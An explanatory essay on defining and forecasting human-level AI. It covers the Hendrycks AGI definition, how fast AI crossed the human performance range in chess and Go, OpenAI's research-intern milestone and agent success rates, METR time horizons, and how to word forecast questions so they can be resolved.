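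In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with a single kind of person, the "well-educated adult". They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as that person's. They adapted psychologists' tests of human abilities to score each model from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI. Although the models tested in 2025 knew a great deal, they fell short of 100% because they were very poor at storing new long-term memories. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which examines how such definitions could settle disputes, approves of the precise comparison group but objects that the definition doesn't specify whether a model may rely on prompting.

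*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to averaging the abilities, because strength in one can hide a serious weakness in another. It proposes a family of averages in which a setting *p* controls how much weaknesses count:

score = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average, so a model that scores 100% on one ability and 25% on another gets 62.5%. With *p* = −1 the same model gets 40%. Since no ability can score above 100%, every version of the average reaches 100% only when all the abilities do. The choice of average therefore changes how close AGI seems, and any date extrapolated from the scores, but not what counts as AGI.

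Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, describes a *Nature* article by Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks which argues that human-level AI is already here. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence as breadth and depth, without requiring perfection or universality. A model that forgets yesterday's conversation could meet that definition but fail the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, even if both groups agreed on every test result. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects people as the yardstick, because human abilities aren't very general, and proposes measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks.

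### How long it takes to cross the human range

The choice of human matters less for a forecast if AI improves quickly. When people's scores follow a bell curve, the 99th percentile is 2.33 standard deviations above the median. A system that gains one standard deviation a year takes 2.3 years to get from the median to the 99th percentile, while a system that gains four takes about seven months.

Progress in chess was much slower. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses Elo ratings, which are calculated from results against other players. A beginner has about 800 points, an average player 1500 and a professional 2200. A 1957 program had about 800. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2902, passing the 2851 of Garry Kasparov, the highest-rated human at the time. Programs therefore gained about 2,100 points in 49 years, or 43 a year. At a steady pace,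 a machine would have needed 16 years to get from an average player's rating to a professional's, and another 15 to reach Kasparov's.

To compare this with the bell curve, suppose that the median rating was 1500 and that Kasparov was the best of a million players. One standard deviation would then be about 280 points, and chess programs would have gained roughly 0.15 standard deviations a year.

| Human named in the forecast | Standard deviations above the median | Delay at the pace of chess | At one a year | At four a year |
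|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile | 1.28 | 8 years | 15 months | 4 months |
| 99th percentile | 2.33 | 15 years | 2.3 years | 7 months |
| Best of a million | 4.86 | 32 years | 4.9 years | 15 months |

Two people who agreed completely about the future of computer chess could therefore have given dates three decades apart for "human-level" play. These figures are rough, because AI Impacts doubts the sources for the 1957 rating and progress was probably uneven. Even "better than the best human" has two possible dates, because the computer Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a match in 1997, nine years before a machine's rating passed the best human's. Progress did not slow after that. The best machine was rated 3558 in 2020, a gain of about 47 points a year since 2006.

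On other tasks, AI took from a few years to decades to move through the human range. In Go, machines needed more than 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman level, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020). In image recognition, they needed only three years to get from an untrained person's level to a trained person's, which is a smaller part of the human range (AI Impacts, 2020). More recently, models took about two years to go from trailing the public's median forecast of world events to matching superforecasters. The choice of percentile matters less to a forecaster who expects the recent pace to continue, but that forecaster should still specify the tasks, because AI may cross the range for one task decades before another.

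### The research intern and the researcher

Companies also use job titles as milestones. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set a deadline of September 2026 for an AI assistant that could do an intern's research work and March 2028 for a more capable AI researcher, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026). OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, that by its own measurements it had reached the first goal.

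It defines a research intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition measures tasks by a skilled researcher's time, although the word "intern" suggests a student. It gives no success rate and doesn't limit how much help the system may get. In the preceding six months, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully had needed at least one human intervention.

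In November, OpenAI published estimates of how often its agents succeeded without any intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Even after OpenAI had declared the goal met, its agents failed or needed help on about two thirds of the longer tasks. That is compatible with the definition, since an intern may ask for help, and human interns might do no better, though nobody gave them the same tasks. The rise since March is large, but it may not all come from better AI, since OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents.

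Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. These results are hard to match to one level of employee, because people who are good at one of these jobs are usually not so much worse at the other.

The research group METR compares models with people who have relevant expertise, rather than with a job title. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's time horizon as how long these people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, the best models would have reached about 11 hours by October 2026. Yet OpenAI's agents succeeded unaided on slightly less than half of the company's own tasks of two to four hours. Both figures can be correct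 because the tasks differ, so a forecast needs to specify the tasks as well as the human and the success rate.

OpenAI's goal for 2028 is vaguer. It wants an automated researcher that advances "deep learning and alignment" under human supervision, a description that could fit a new graduate or the head of a laboratory. The AI Impacts survey used a more specific milestone. Given one sentence describing a research question, the AI must run the study and write a paper that a leading machine-learning conference could accept, without further human input. In 2023, respondents expected AI to reach this milestone in 19 years, or about 2042. OpenAI's date is 14 years earlier, but people may supervise its system, so it could meet the company's goal and still fail the survey's test.

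### Writing a question that can be settled

A forecast question has to specify the people, the tasks and the standard, and also who will judge the result. A question about translation could read:

> By the end of 2028, will a single AI system translate 300 unpublished Chinese news articles into English, without human help, at least as well as professional translators?

This still leaves room for dispute, so the question should specify that the organizers will draw the translators at random from the members of a named association, and whether those translators may use AI. Other professional translators could then compare whole articles without knowing which version is the machine's. The system might pass if it meets a non-inferiority test with a five-point margin. If cost matters, the question should include a price limit.

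Fixing the date of the human baseline, as the 2019 survey did, keeps the standard from changing but makes the test harder to run. Researchers in 2028 could not hire the median translator of 2019, so they would need translations saved from that time.

A forecasting question also needs a rule for what happens if its test disappears. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) asked when that competition would recognize an AI for passing the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person. Metaculus resolved it as "Ambiguous". Naming a panel or a substitute test in advance would make this less likely.

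Even a precise question can fail to measure what people want to know, and the one about weakly general AI may have this problem. Some forecasters therefore ask about AI's effects instead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel's predictions of where AI will rank by 2040 on a scale of technologies' impact on society, where credit cards are a "technology of the decade". The panel's expectations had risen over the previous nine months. This kind of question needs no human baseline, but the judges will have to agree on how much of the change in society AI caused.
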